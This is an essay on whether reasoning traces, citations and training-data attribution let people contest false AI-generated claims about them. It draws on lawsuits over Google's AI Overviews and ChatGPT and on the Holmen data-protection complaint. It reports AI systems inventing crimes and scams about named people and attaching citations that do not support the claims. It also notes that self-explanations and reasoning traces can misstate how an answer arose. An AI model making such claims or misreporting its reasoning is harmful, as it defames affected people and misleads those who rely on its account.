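# Could visible model reasoning let affected people contest AI-generated claims about them?

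## What a person needs in order to dispute a machine-written claim

Chatbots and AI search tools run on language models, programs that generate text piece by piece from patterns in a very large body of writing. Some of their statements about named people and organisations are false, for example that a man committed a crime, that a borrower is a poor risk, or that a research project has no value. One possible safeguard is visible reasoning, which means anything that shows how an output arose, from the text a model writes before its answer to the web pages it drew on. It is unclear whether this would help someone contest a false statement, meaning dispute it before a person or body that can correct it and has a duty to answer. One difficulty is that the affected person, the one the statement is about, is often not the user who read it.

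Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, and the answer includes a false claim that she was convicted of fraud. The employer rejects her application with the standard email.

### Five things a company could show

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Each new piece of text depends on the text before it, so the trace can shape the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for software developers, describes the model restating the question, trying approaches and abandoning those that fail. In the applicant's case, the trace might contain a line matching her name to an old court report.

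A trace summary is a shortened, rewritten version of that text. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the original. The company's newest models return neither by default. Each of their responses includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software can send back but cannot read. According to OpenAI's documentation, its programming interface does not return the reasoning text either.

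Retrieved sources are pages or documents that the system finds by turning the user's question into a search. The system copies passages from them into the model's input, and the model writes an answer with links. Some systems have the model insert the links as it writes, while others match sentences to pages afterwards.

Training-data attribution traces a model's output back to the documents used to train it. Some methods search those documents for passages that resemble the output. Others estimate how much the output would change if the developer had left out a given document. Both need access to the training data, which few companies publish.

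A self-explanation is a model's reply when a user asks why it wrote something. The model generates this reply the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in the process requires the reply to draw on a record of the computation behind the first answer. Plausible reasons are easy to generate. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an essay on generative AI in public administration, warns that overworked officials could rubber-stamp machine recommendations that come with machine-written reasons.

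The employer may see the links and perhaps a summary, and can ask a follow-up question, while the applicant sees only an email. She could put the same question to the same chatbot, but the wording of its answers is usually partly random, and the search results or the model itself may have changed since. If the new answer doesn't mention the conviction, she has learned little about what the employer read.

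### Whether the claim is false, where it came from, who is at fault

The applicant needs no help with the first of these. She knows she has no conviction, and a criminal-record certificate will usually persuade anyone willing to look at it.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a formal account of why such evidence matters so much. They consider systems that score people from recorded features. Let y be the fact that a decision-maker cares about and cannot observe, such as whether a borrower will repay. Let x be the person's true features and x̃ the features on file. A decision is "normatively correct" if it matches y. It is "epistemically correct" if it follows the rule "decide 1 when p(x) > τ, otherwise 0", where p(x) is the true probability that y = 1 given x, and τ is the threshold that sets how much risk of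 error the decision-maker accepts. The actual decision uses an estimated probability, p̂(x̃), so it can be wrong because the model is poor or because the features on file are inaccurate.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision. The first is an error in the person's file, such as a false fraud conviction, whose correction would change the outcome. The second is an overruling fact that the decision-maker neglected. The third is proof that equally well-supported models disagree about the person.

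They argue that the usual tools of explainable AI do worse. One such tool, LIME, estimates how each feature raises or lowers a model's prediction for cases similar to a given one. Suppose it indicates that a woman would be more likely to get a loan if she asked for a larger one. That seems wrong to her, and if she is right, the model is inaccurate for some cases like hers, but it may still have judged hers correctly.

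The applicant has less of an advantage when the claim is a prediction. No document can prove that someone will repay a loan next year, so a person labeled a poor credit risk by a system has much more use for the inputs and scoring method than a person labeled a convict by a chatbot.

Knowing where an error came from matters mainly for getting it fixed. If a news site published a false story, the site has to change it. If the model confused the applicant with someone of the same name, there may be no false page to correct. The accusation might also have come from the employer's own question. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also notes that the source of an error sometimes lies outside the model's internal logic. Partly for that reason, it frames contestability in terms of "information", a looser notion than explanation.

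Fault is harder to settle because several organisations may have been involved: the model's developer, the search provider, the publisher of a page, the firm that built the hiring software, and the employer who believed the answer. Balayn, Pi and colleagues (2024), in *From Stem to Stern*, call this the "many hands problem" and ask who must respond to a challenge. A trace could help distinguish the search provider's error from the model's, but it could not show how much weight the employer gave to the answer. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that when a human makes the final decision, the person challenging it needs to understand the human's role too.

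### The steps of contestation

Scholars divide the process in slightly different ways. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) sets out a sequence by Lyons and colleagues that runs from the decision, through notice of it and notice that one may challenge it, to an explanation, a means of starting the challenge and a review. For a claim that a chatbot makes to a third party, six steps seem necessary:

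1. Notice that the claim exists. The employer has little reason to mention it, and the company that runs the chatbot does not know how to reach the applicant.
2. Access to the claim: the exact words, the date, and preferably the question that prompted them.
3. Grounds for dispute, which means evidence that the claim is wrong and sometimes evidence of how it arose.
4. A forum, such as a court, a regulator or an independent complaints office. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) insists that reviewers have access to the record and that their jurisdiction not depend on the provider's discretion.
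5. A duty to answer, on a fixed timetable.
6. A remedy that lasts. The correction has to hold when the next employer asks in different words.

Visible reasoning bears on the third step and a little on the second. The applicant has already failed at the first.

Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that research and regulation wrongly treat an explanation as a means of challenge, for decisions of every kind. Its list of failures partly matches the steps above: opacity, explanation without evidence, evidence without a forum, a forum without standards, and standards without a remedy (a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record). Stewart thinks most existing effort goes into reducing opacity.

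Stewart also assembled 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. In those with a result, people who had at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people without access succeeded in 1 of 11. He then separated the cases by how good the organisation's explanation was.

| Quality of the explanation | Success with access to evidence | Success without access |
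|---|---|---|
| High | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

The table suggests that a good explanation made no difference to the outcome, whether or not a person had evidence, but the support for this is weak. The right-hand column holds only 13 cases, and Stewart says that the gap between the columns almost certainly reflects selection, since lawyers decline cases they cannot prove and strong cases may win both the documents and the verdict. A single researcher coded all the cases, and in borderline ones he credited plaintiffs with partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim about the system. Such plaintiffs were probably more likely to win anyway. Access was not always enough, either. Six suits against online platforms failed on points of law, chiefly the American statute that shields platforms from liability for what their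 users post, even though the plaintiffs had examined the algorithms in detail.

Stewart proposes a right to test. A person facing an adverse decision could submit up to 50 altered inputs to the same version of the model and see whether the result changes. He designed this for scores and rankings, but something similar might help the applicant. She could ask about her own name with a different town or profession attached, and if the model still reported the conviction, a mix-up with a namesake would look likely. She would first need the employer's question and the model version, which takes her back to step two.

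### A right to contest, or better oversight

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) makes the fullest legal case for letting individuals challenge AI decisions. American proposals at the time concentrated on governing whole systems before deployment. Kaminski and Urban also argue for an individual right, modeled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes something away from a person. They think such a right would fit a long tradition in American law and could extend beyond government decisions.

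Their typology has two axes. A contestation *rule* fixes in advance what notice a person must get, how long she has to complain, and how long the other side has to reply. A contestation *standard* establishes a right to contest but leaves others to work out the procedure. On the other axis, a *procedural* right governs how a challenge runs, while a *substantive* right also supplies the grounds on which it can succeed. Combining the axes gives four archetypes, which differ greatly in what they offer the applicant. Under a substantive rule, the chatbot company might have 30 days to delete any criminal allegation that no court record supports. Under a procedural standard, she might get only a web form the company designed, with no test that the company has to meet.

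Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, already contains a right to contest decisions but gives little detail about how to exercise it. On its face, that right would not cover the applicant, because it applies to decisions based solely on automated processing and a human turned her down. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is broader. *Approaches adopted to the “right to contest” AI decisions* (Svetlichnaya, 2025) reports that participating states must ensure that people get enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed", and that they can complain to an authority. However, the convention places its obligations on states and leaves the regulation of companies to national law.

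If the applicant did have a right and a forum, *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone must justify the decision, which is more than explaining it. In the paper's example, a lender's system took an applicant's age into account. That explains a refusal but doesn't justify it under anti-discrimination law, unless the lender can point to a permissible policy, such as requiring borrowers to be of legal age and to finish repaying before they retire.

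Dignum and colleagues model the challenge as a dialogue in which each side must answer the other's last argument with a stronger one. In the fraud case, the employer's representative might begin by asserting that the application should fail. The applicant denies it, so the representative must give a reason, which is that the firm does not hire people with fraud convictions and she has one. She disputes that she has a conviction. The representative must then point to the input behind the claim, such as a search result, and she shows that it concerns a woman with the same name but a different date of birth. If the representative has no stronger reply, the appeal succeeds. Dignum and colleagues assume that nobody can see inside the system, so the applicant can win without a reasoning trace, but she needs the search result and an opponent who is obliged to keep replying. The scheme is a proposal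 with an early prototype, and they acknowledge that it still needs empirical validation.

Others think individual rights are the wrong remedy. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay on appeals against automated decisions, cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which suggests that adding human review to a statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes. It also argues that appeals are unfair because wealthier and better-informed people are more likely to make them, whether or not the machine was wrong. The essay argues instead for a right to a well-calibrated system, enforced by a mandatory audit or an ombudsman. Luminate's *The Data Delusion* (2020) adds that much of the harm is collective, because systems sort people into groups using other people's data. Impact assessments, in which an organisation studies a system's likely harms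 before using it, are another remedy that doesn't depend on individuals appealing.

The essay's main example is MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Of the 40,195 claims that its algorithm tagged as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, about 85 per cent were not. Officials working with the system in the same period erred about 44 per cent of the time. The essay treats this as a sign of poor human judgment, but it is roughly half the machine's error rate, and the essay gives no error rate for cases where a claimant brought officials proof. Meehl's finding also concerns prediction, whereas looking up a conviction in a court register takes very little judgment.

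The accuracy argument for audits seems weak against a right to correct false statements of fact. An audit might find that a chatbot invents criminal records for a small share of the people it describes, but that finding would not clear any one of them. Stewart makes the same objection to hiring audits, since a rejected candidate can't learn anything about her own rejection from an aggregate disparity. The fairness argument is stronger, and audits also have the important advantage that they don't depend on the affected person finding out about the claim. Kaminski's earlier article *Binary Governance* (2019) explains part of the disagreement. Systemic tools are the natural choice if the aim is to reduce error and bias overall. Individual rights are needed as well if the aim is to protect a person's dignity or to ensure that a decision has an acceptable justification.

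### Faithfulness and citation support

Even an applicant who obtains the employer's screen, including the links, needs to know what a link is evidence of. Citation support is whether the claim in the answer appears on the cited page, which she can check by opening the page. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason or citation reflects what actually produced the output. To establish that, someone has to experiment, for example by removing the page and running the question again.

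A citation can faithfully identify the source that led a model to make a claim even if that source doesn't support the claim. Suppose the system fetched a report of a fraud trial at which the applicant appeared as a witness, and the model attributed the conviction to her. The model wouldn't have made the claim without that report, so the citation identifies the cause, but the report never says she has a conviction. This is about the best position she could hope for in disputing the claim, because the employer could see the mistake in a minute.

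The applicant is worse off in the reverse case, where the model absorbed a namesake's conviction from its training data and would have written the same sentence without a search. The system then finds and attaches a blog post that repeats the accusation against her. The post supports the claim but played no part in producing it. She might spend months getting the blogger to take it down, and the chatbot would still give the next employer the same answer. Reasoning traces carry a similar risk because they can leave out what influenced an answer, and researchers have measured how often this happens.

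A citation can also pass both checks while the claim is false, because the cited page is wrong. The applicant then has to deal with the publisher as well as the chatbot company.

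## Sources shown beside the claim: lawsuits over Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT

Google shows links next to its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above many of its search results. Someone whom an Overview falsely describes can search for her own name and see the claim and some sources, which is more than the job applicant had. Several people and companies have sued after doing this. Two publishers in Munich used the links to win an injunction, but Google has cited the same links to argue that readers could find the mistake themselves.

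### How a search answer is put together

An accusation can enter a search at the query stage, before the system has fetched any pages. While the user types, the search engine suggests ways to complete the query, based on what other people have searched for. The system may then rewrite the finished query as several searches. In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete suggested the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to people who typed the name of an online shop.

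The search engine then retrieves pages and ranks them by how closely their words and meaning match the query, so a high-ranking page can be about the wrong company. If nobody has ever accused the shop of running a scam, the best match for its name plus "scam" may well be a page about a different firm with a similar name.

The model then writes one continuous answer from passages of the retrieved pages and what it learned in training. The passages are often fragments, so a sentence such as "the company sends invoices after phone calls" may appear without the heading that named the company. The basic method has no separate step to check whether "the company" in a passage is the company in the question. The wording of the question also matters, since a model asked about a scam is likely to write about scams.

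Finally, Google's system attaches links. According to Munich Regional Court I (2026), a link symbol follows each section of the Overview, and clicking it opens a box of search results that may be relevant to that section, as a reference or for further searching. This is a weak guarantee, because a page can be relevant to a paragraph about subscription traps without mentioning the company accused in it.

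It is hard to tell from the finished answer which of these steps failed, but the links narrow it down. If a linked page is about a different person or firm, the system probably retrieved the wrong page or mixed up two passages. If the page is about the right one but doesn't contain the claim, the model probably introduced the error while writing. If none of the pages is related to the claim, the model may have taken it from its training data.

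### The Munich publishers

The plaintiffs in Munich were a publishing house with 12 brands, which sells its publications through an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and *Betrugsmasche* produced an Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the Overview, customers unknowingly took out paid subscriptions, and the firm ignored letters and often changed its name so that people could not trace it. It ended with advice, such as not paying unjustified bills and finding a specialist lawyer.

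A second search six days later produced much the same message in different wording. This version listed another company's name as an "also known as" for the shop and included a new claim that customers received unexpected bills after phone calls they couldn't remember.

The publishers had no connection to that other company. Its name and the shop's both contained the German word for publisher and the number 24, which may have caused the confusion. Both Overviews linked to a law firm's article that warned about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

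Their lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The Overviews eventually changed, and later versions warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning.

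The publishers also had to prove that the Overviews had existed, because Google would not concede that its system had displayed them. The court relied on copies that someone had emailed at the time and on a printout of a full page of results. An affected person who hears about such a claim a month later, from someone who kept no copy, would have much more trouble proving that it had appeared.

### What the links proved

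German law distinguishes two kinds of responsibility for a harmful statement. A search engine that helps people find other people's pages is an "indirect interferer" and has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. A "direct interferer" is responsible for its own statement, and a court can issue an injunction against it without proof of fault. Munich Regional Court I classified Google as a direct interferer on three grounds.

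One was that the Overview presented the results in its own words and structure. The opening "Yes", the list of typical features of the scam and the advice to readers went beyond anything on the linked pages, and only Google could influence the algorithms that produced them.

The court relied "above all" on the fact that some of the claims appeared in none of the linked sources. No linked page connected the publishers with the other company or accused them of frequently changing names. The court therefore treated these claims as Google's own statements.

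The remaining ground was that the publishers would otherwise have no adequate remedy. They could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never accused them of anything. Requiring Google to remove only obvious violations would not adequately protect them either, because nobody could tell that the claims were false without investigating.

The links were more useful for showing who had made the statement than for showing that it was false. An accusation can be true even if the linked page doesn't support it. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that the alleged business connection did not exist, and Google offered no substantial reply.

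For one claim, though, the court did use a link as evidence of falsity. It reasoned that the passage about unexpected bills after phone calls was recognisably based on the law firm's article, which was about somebody else. This assumes that the system drew on the linked article when it wrote the passage, which nobody had tested and the publishers could not test. The assumption seems reasonable here, but it would be less safe for a system that adds links after writing the text.

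Google's lawyers also looked for support elsewhere. They submitted customer reviews and forum posts about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and unfriendly service, and argued that the Overview was based on information from third-party websites. The court replied that the reviews described dissatisfied customers, not people who had subscribed without knowing it, and that anonymous reviews could not prove a claim true.

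That mattered because Google had the burden of proof for the most damaging factual claims, so the publishers did not have to show that they answered the phone. The publishers also wanted to stop Google from claiming that they worked with a debt collection agency mentioned in the Overview. This request failed because the court did not consider the claim damaging enough to shift the burden to Google, and the sworn statement did not cover it. A second request, about selling subscriptions in a dubious way, failed because the court found no such sentence in either Overview, although the first Overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends with almost the same words. The publishers won on almost everything else, and Google has to pay 80 per cent of the court costs.

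The court's treatment of opinions gives companies some incentive to show fewer reasons for AI-generated claims. The court classified the statement that the shop was known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly. It noted that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had recently allowed a critical assessment for which nobody could give verifiable reasons. The Overview, however, did contain reasons, and they were false. A bare statement that the shop seemed untrustworthy might have been harder to challenge, although Google might still have lost, because the court also gave less weight to an opinion that an algorithm had generated and no person held.

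### Whether readers should have checked

At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users can see from the links that an Overview is based on other people's pages. It said these users can compare the Overview with those pages and know not to trust AI blindly.

The court accepted that users might be able to make the comparison, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. German press law already treats headlines this way, because many people read only the front page. An Overview is also complete in itself, and the court found nothing in the text suggesting that it might be unreliable. The court also noted that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

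Another problem with Google's argument, which the court did not mention, is that opening the link could easily have made the accusation more convincing. The Overviews had said the shop traded under other names, including the other company's. A customer who opened the law firm's article would have found a warning about that company and could have concluded that it was the shop under another name. The publishers could see at once that the article was not about them, but a stranger would need to know something about the companies to tell.

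The visible sources also worked against Google. The court pointed out that Google could compare the Overview with the linked pages without contacting whoever wrote them, and that it had failed to do so even after the publishers complained. Google had objected that the complaint revealed no obvious violation, since Google could not know whether the companies were connected. The court replied that the duty to check should not depend on the violation being obvious. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this part of the judgment may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an Overview is. It is probably the most useful part for affected people, because they can complain that the source does not mention them, which gives the company something specific to check.

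Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search results. According to Grünecker, the judges thought that users understand such texts as summaries of third-party websites, and that the operator merely provides the technical framework. The two decisions don't directly conflict because the legal claims were different, but the Berlin court's view of users is close to the one Google put forward in Munich.

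Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, counts the courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as agreeing with Munich's. The Hamm court gave permission for an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle and, according to the trade news site PPC Land, dismissed the claim because the Overview was not false.

The Munich judgment is provisional because the publishers had applied for interim relief, and full proceedings could still end differently. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes a statement in which Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and announced that it would appeal. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* says that Google had one month to appeal and that it was not known whether it had. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's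 own words* (2026) quotes a June 2026 statement in which Google repeated its argument that "people can dig deeper and verify".

### The reader who had the document

An American court had accepted an argument similar to Google's a year earlier, although the facts were unusually favourable to the defendant, OpenAI. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued over an answer ChatGPT gave in 2023 to the journalist Fred Riehl, who was using it to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to *Defamation in the AI Age*, a review of such cases by the law firm Haynes Boone, the answer described Walters as "accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of this.

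Riehl had a copy of the court complaint and had already pasted parts of it into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then entered a web link to the document. ChatGPT at first replied that it could not open links, but later produced the false summary. Within about an hour and a half, Riehl had established that the claim about Walters was untrue, and he never published it.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI before trial on 19 May 2025, for three independent reasons. First, she found that the answer was not defamatory, because a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken it as fact. Riehl had the document, had seen several warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and did not believe the answer. Second, she found that Walters could not show the necessary fault on OpenAI's part. Third, she found that he had no damages to recover. He had conceded that he suffered no actual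 loss, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Each of these reasons would have been enough on its own, so Walters's loss can't be attributed to Riehl's ability to check the source. That ability clearly helped OpenAI, though, because defamation is about harm to a person's reputation with others, and Riehl, the only other person known to have read this answer, had the means to reject it and did.

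Better, more visible sources beside a claim therefore make it easier for an affected person to show that the claim is baseless, but also easier for the company to argue that any reasonable reader would have noticed. The company's argument seems much weaker for a search engine than it was for ChatGPT in Walters's case. Riehl was a journalist working on a story about the document that ChatGPT got wrong. Someone deciding whether to order a magazine has no such document and little reason to look for one. The Decoder refers to studies in which users almost never clicked on the sources in AI Overviews.

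Evidence of what readers did would help settle the matter. Google presumably has records of how often people open the links under an Overview, and a plaintiff could request them in American litigation. She could also look for people who believed the claim. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an Overview's alleged claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River alleges that the linked pages did not support the claim and that customers cancelled contracts after reading the Overview. If it can prove this, its case will be much stronger than Walters's was, because it can show both that readers believed the claim and that it lost money as a result.

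### "According to Wikipedia"

James Keene is an author and television producer who went to prison on a drug conviction in the 1990s. While he was there, the FBI recruited him to befriend Larry Hall, a convicted kidnapper whom investigators suspected of several murders. The television series *Black Bird* tells the story. In 2025 Keene sued Google for defamation in Illinois, and the case is now before a federal court in Chicago.

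*Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a small website that covers AI litigation, describes the amended complaint Keene filed on 14 October 2026. He alleges that in late May 2025 Google's answers described him as serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia". A later answer allegedly attributed the sentence to the murders of three women. The complaint states that the Wikipedia article contained no such thing. The allegations have not yet gone to trial.

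Hall is serving a life sentence, and articles about Keene nearly always discuss Hall too. The system most likely found pages about Keene and then attributed Hall's sentence to him, although no court has made a finding on this. If so, the error differs from the one in Munich, where the system retrieved a page about the wrong company, and Keene could not have prevented it by having a false page taken down.

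Naming Wikipedia probably made the claim more believable to readers, but also unusually easy to refute. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of its articles, so anyone can look up what the page contained in May 2025. The owner of an ordinary website may change a page without leaving a trace.

Keene has to do more than refute the claim. The court is treating him as a limited public figure, meaning someone prominent in connection with a particular matter, so he must also prove "actual malice". In American law, this means that Google knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A mistaken citation shows that the system made an error, but not what anyone at Google knew about it.

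Keene responds that he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025, and again after a further statement on 27 June. According to the legal complaint, Google apologised privately and blamed the statements on an unknown error by its AI platform. If that is accurate, Google accepted that the claims were wrong but did not tell Keene how they had arisen, and the only explanation he saw was the reference to Wikipedia.

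Google's defence relied partly on disclaimers. In a January 2026 brief, it argued that the warnings accompanying AI Overviews would keep ordinary users from taking them as statements of fact, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of Keene's case to go ahead. Bot Mutiny reports that the judge considered it disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. He has therefore not yet decided whether a disclaimer would protect Google if users did see one. Google also relied on disclaimers in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), where a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the claim in July.

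A more prominent disclaimer should surely count for more. TCI Law describes the current one as small grey text at the end of the Overview, reading "AI responses may include mistakes". The firm thinks a prominent notice at the top might carry some weight with a German court, but doubts that the existing one is enough. It also notes that the Munich judgment does not make clear whether the notice was there in January. Even a prominent warning would appear above true answers as well as false ones, so someone who read that Keene was serving a life sentence would have no particular reason to doubt it.

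### The next answer

Keene's amended complaint alleges that the false statements continued for well over a year after he first objected. The wording kept changing.

| Date | What Google's answer contained, according to Keene |
|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | He is serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia" |
| 15 June 2026 | He is serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina |
| 8 July 2026 | He is a successful dealer in drugs and guns |
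| 27 September 2026 | He is a former drug-dealing kingpin |
| 28 September 2026 | He received ten years in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons |

In the complaint, Keene denies that he ever sold guns, faced a weapons charge or was a kingpin. The later answers are harder to contest than the earlier ones because they mix false details with a real drug conviction. A judge or jury might regard "kingpin" as exaggeration. It is also unclear how much his 2025 complaints about a life sentence would help him show that Google was reckless about a 2026 statement on guns. Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny published its report.

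Google cannot remove a false claim by deleting one article, as a newspaper can after losing a libel case, because its system writes a new Overview for each search, and a small change in the user's question can bring up other pages. Keene alleges, among other things, that a search about his net worth produced an answer saying the name belonged to a criminal. Blocking the original sentence about a life term would not have blocked that answer.

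Google argued before Munich Regional Court I that an injunction was unnecessary because the offending texts no longer appeared. The court disagreed, since Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty for repetition, and its algorithms might produce the claims again. The order prohibits eight listed claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts generally read such orders to cover rewordings with the same essential content. This is better protection than Keene would get from winning damages, because it gives Google a continuing reason to prevent a recurrence. But the publishers would have to file a new application to stop a new accusation, for example that they sell counterfeit books. They would also have to notice any repetition themselves and save a copy of it.

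Google could do more to prevent false claims, but the options have drawbacks. It could stop showing Overviews for searches that combine a company's name with words such as "scam". TCI Law considers a more drastic version, in which the AI makes no negative statements about people or companies, and objects that users would lose useful warnings, such as an answer that a suspicious email is a phishing attempt. More narrowly, Google could check each damaging claim against the linked pages before showing it, and leave it out if they don't mention the person. That would probably have caught the claim that tied the publishers to the other company. It might well miss Keene's case, because the pages mention him and a life sentence but don't attribute the sentence to him.

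The affected person cannot tell from outside which of these measures, if any, Google has taken. When the Munich publishers saw the corrected Overview, they could not know whether Google had fixed the confusion between the two companies or whether that day's search had happened to produce a better answer.

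## False claims with no source: the Holmen complaint and tools that trace where an output came from

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons. ChatGPT did not yet have web search, so unlike the Munich publishers and James Keene, Holmen had no pages beside the claim to check for the accusation. No document that accuses him has come to light.

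### True details in an invented story

The Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) reproduced the answer in a complaint it filed for Holmen with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. ChatGPT described him as a man who "gained attention due to a tragic event". According to the answer, two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near the family home in Trondheim in December 2020, and a court had convicted him of murdering them and attempting to murder his third son, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

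Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but he does come from Trondheim and have three sons. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports him saying that the story also got their age gap roughly right. These details make the story more dangerous, because a neighbour would recognise him in it, and a stranger who checked his home town and family would find that both matched. The story's 21-year prison sentence is also realistic, since that is the ordinary maximum in Norway.

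Holmen found out because he was the user as well as the affected person. He has no way of knowing whether ChatGPT gave anyone else the same answer. He told the BBC that his greatest fear was that someone could read the answer and believe it, since some people think "there is no smoke without fire".

### The duty to keep personal data accurate

The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which also applies in Norway. That article requires a company to keep the personal data it processes accurate, and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Neither article requires Holmen to show that anyone believed the story or that he lost money, which makes this route easier than the defamation suit Mark Walters lost.

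In the complaint, noyb argues that because the answer was about Holmen and was false, OpenAI must have failed to take every reasonable step. It also cites OpenAI's warning that its output may not accurately reflect real people, and treats this as an admission that the company cannot comply. That reasoning seems too quick, since a company could take every reasonable step and still make some mistakes. But a warning does not correct a mistake. A noyb lawyer made that point in an extract republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, objecting to companies that spread false information and then add a small disclaimer.

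Holmen had first complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a template answer. OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. OpenAI was still reviewing the case when The Decoder reported on it, and said it was researching ways to make its models more accurate.

OpenAI had already faced a complaint from noyb in Austria (Fortune, 2024). It concerned inaccurate data and, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complainant being unable to access the personal information behind the answers. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about the complainant but could not correct an individual false detail. Blocking would do Holmen little harm, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot about him. It would be a poor remedy for a politician, and it could also block answers about anyone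 with the same name. A name filter might also miss questions that identify the person in some other way.

The complaint asks the authority for three things:

- an order to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model, meaning to train it further so that it gives accurate results about Holmen
- a temporary restriction on processing his data, with notice to everyone who received the output
- a fine

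Only the notice to recipients would reach other people who had read the story, if there are any. OpenAI would have to search its stored conversations to find them.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether fine-tuning has worked. Suppose the model still produced the accusation in one answer out of a hundred. Someone who asked 100 times would have about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. They would need about 300 clean answers in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in a hundred, and those answers would cover only one wording of the question. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports noyb's concern that the false data may remain inside the system after the update, where users cannot check.

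No authority has ruled on any of this. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment usually takes the lead, and OpenAI has an office in Dublin. noyb tried to avoid a transfer to Ireland by arguing that the Dublin office consists mostly of sales staff and has no real power over the model. The complaint has twelve numbered paragraphs on jurisdiction and three on accuracy. The case went to Ireland anyway, as did the Austrian complaint. The latest entry in noyb's public log is an update from the Irish Data Protection Commission, as lead authority, on 30 June 2025. The group still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing it.

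### Why there was no document to correct

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts to make the model better at predicting text. Training on a news article changes many of these numbers slightly. It does not store the article as a separate record that the model can look up, although models can reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that occur often in the training data.

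To answer a question without searching, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

None of these factors measures whether the resulting sentence is true. They suggest how the Holmen story could have arisen, although nobody outside OpenAI can test this explanation. A question like "Who is X?" usually precedes a short biography of someone well known. If the model has little information about X, a vague opening about a tragic event may still be fairly probable. After that opening, a death, a trial and a prison term become likely continuations, and "Norwegian" makes 21 years a likely length for the term.

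The true details are harder to explain. Only about one Norwegian in 25 lives in Trondheim, so guessing the city would have taken luck, as would guessing that he had three sons. The training data may well have contained something about Holmen, such as a local news item or a social media page, but The Decoder found it unclear where the details came from. If such a source existed, it was accurate, so correcting it would not have helped him.

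### Searching the training data for matching text

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit in Seattle, publishes the data for its OLMo models, so people can search it for the origin of a phrase. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes an OLMo answer and shows training documents containing the same words. For the largest OLMo model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

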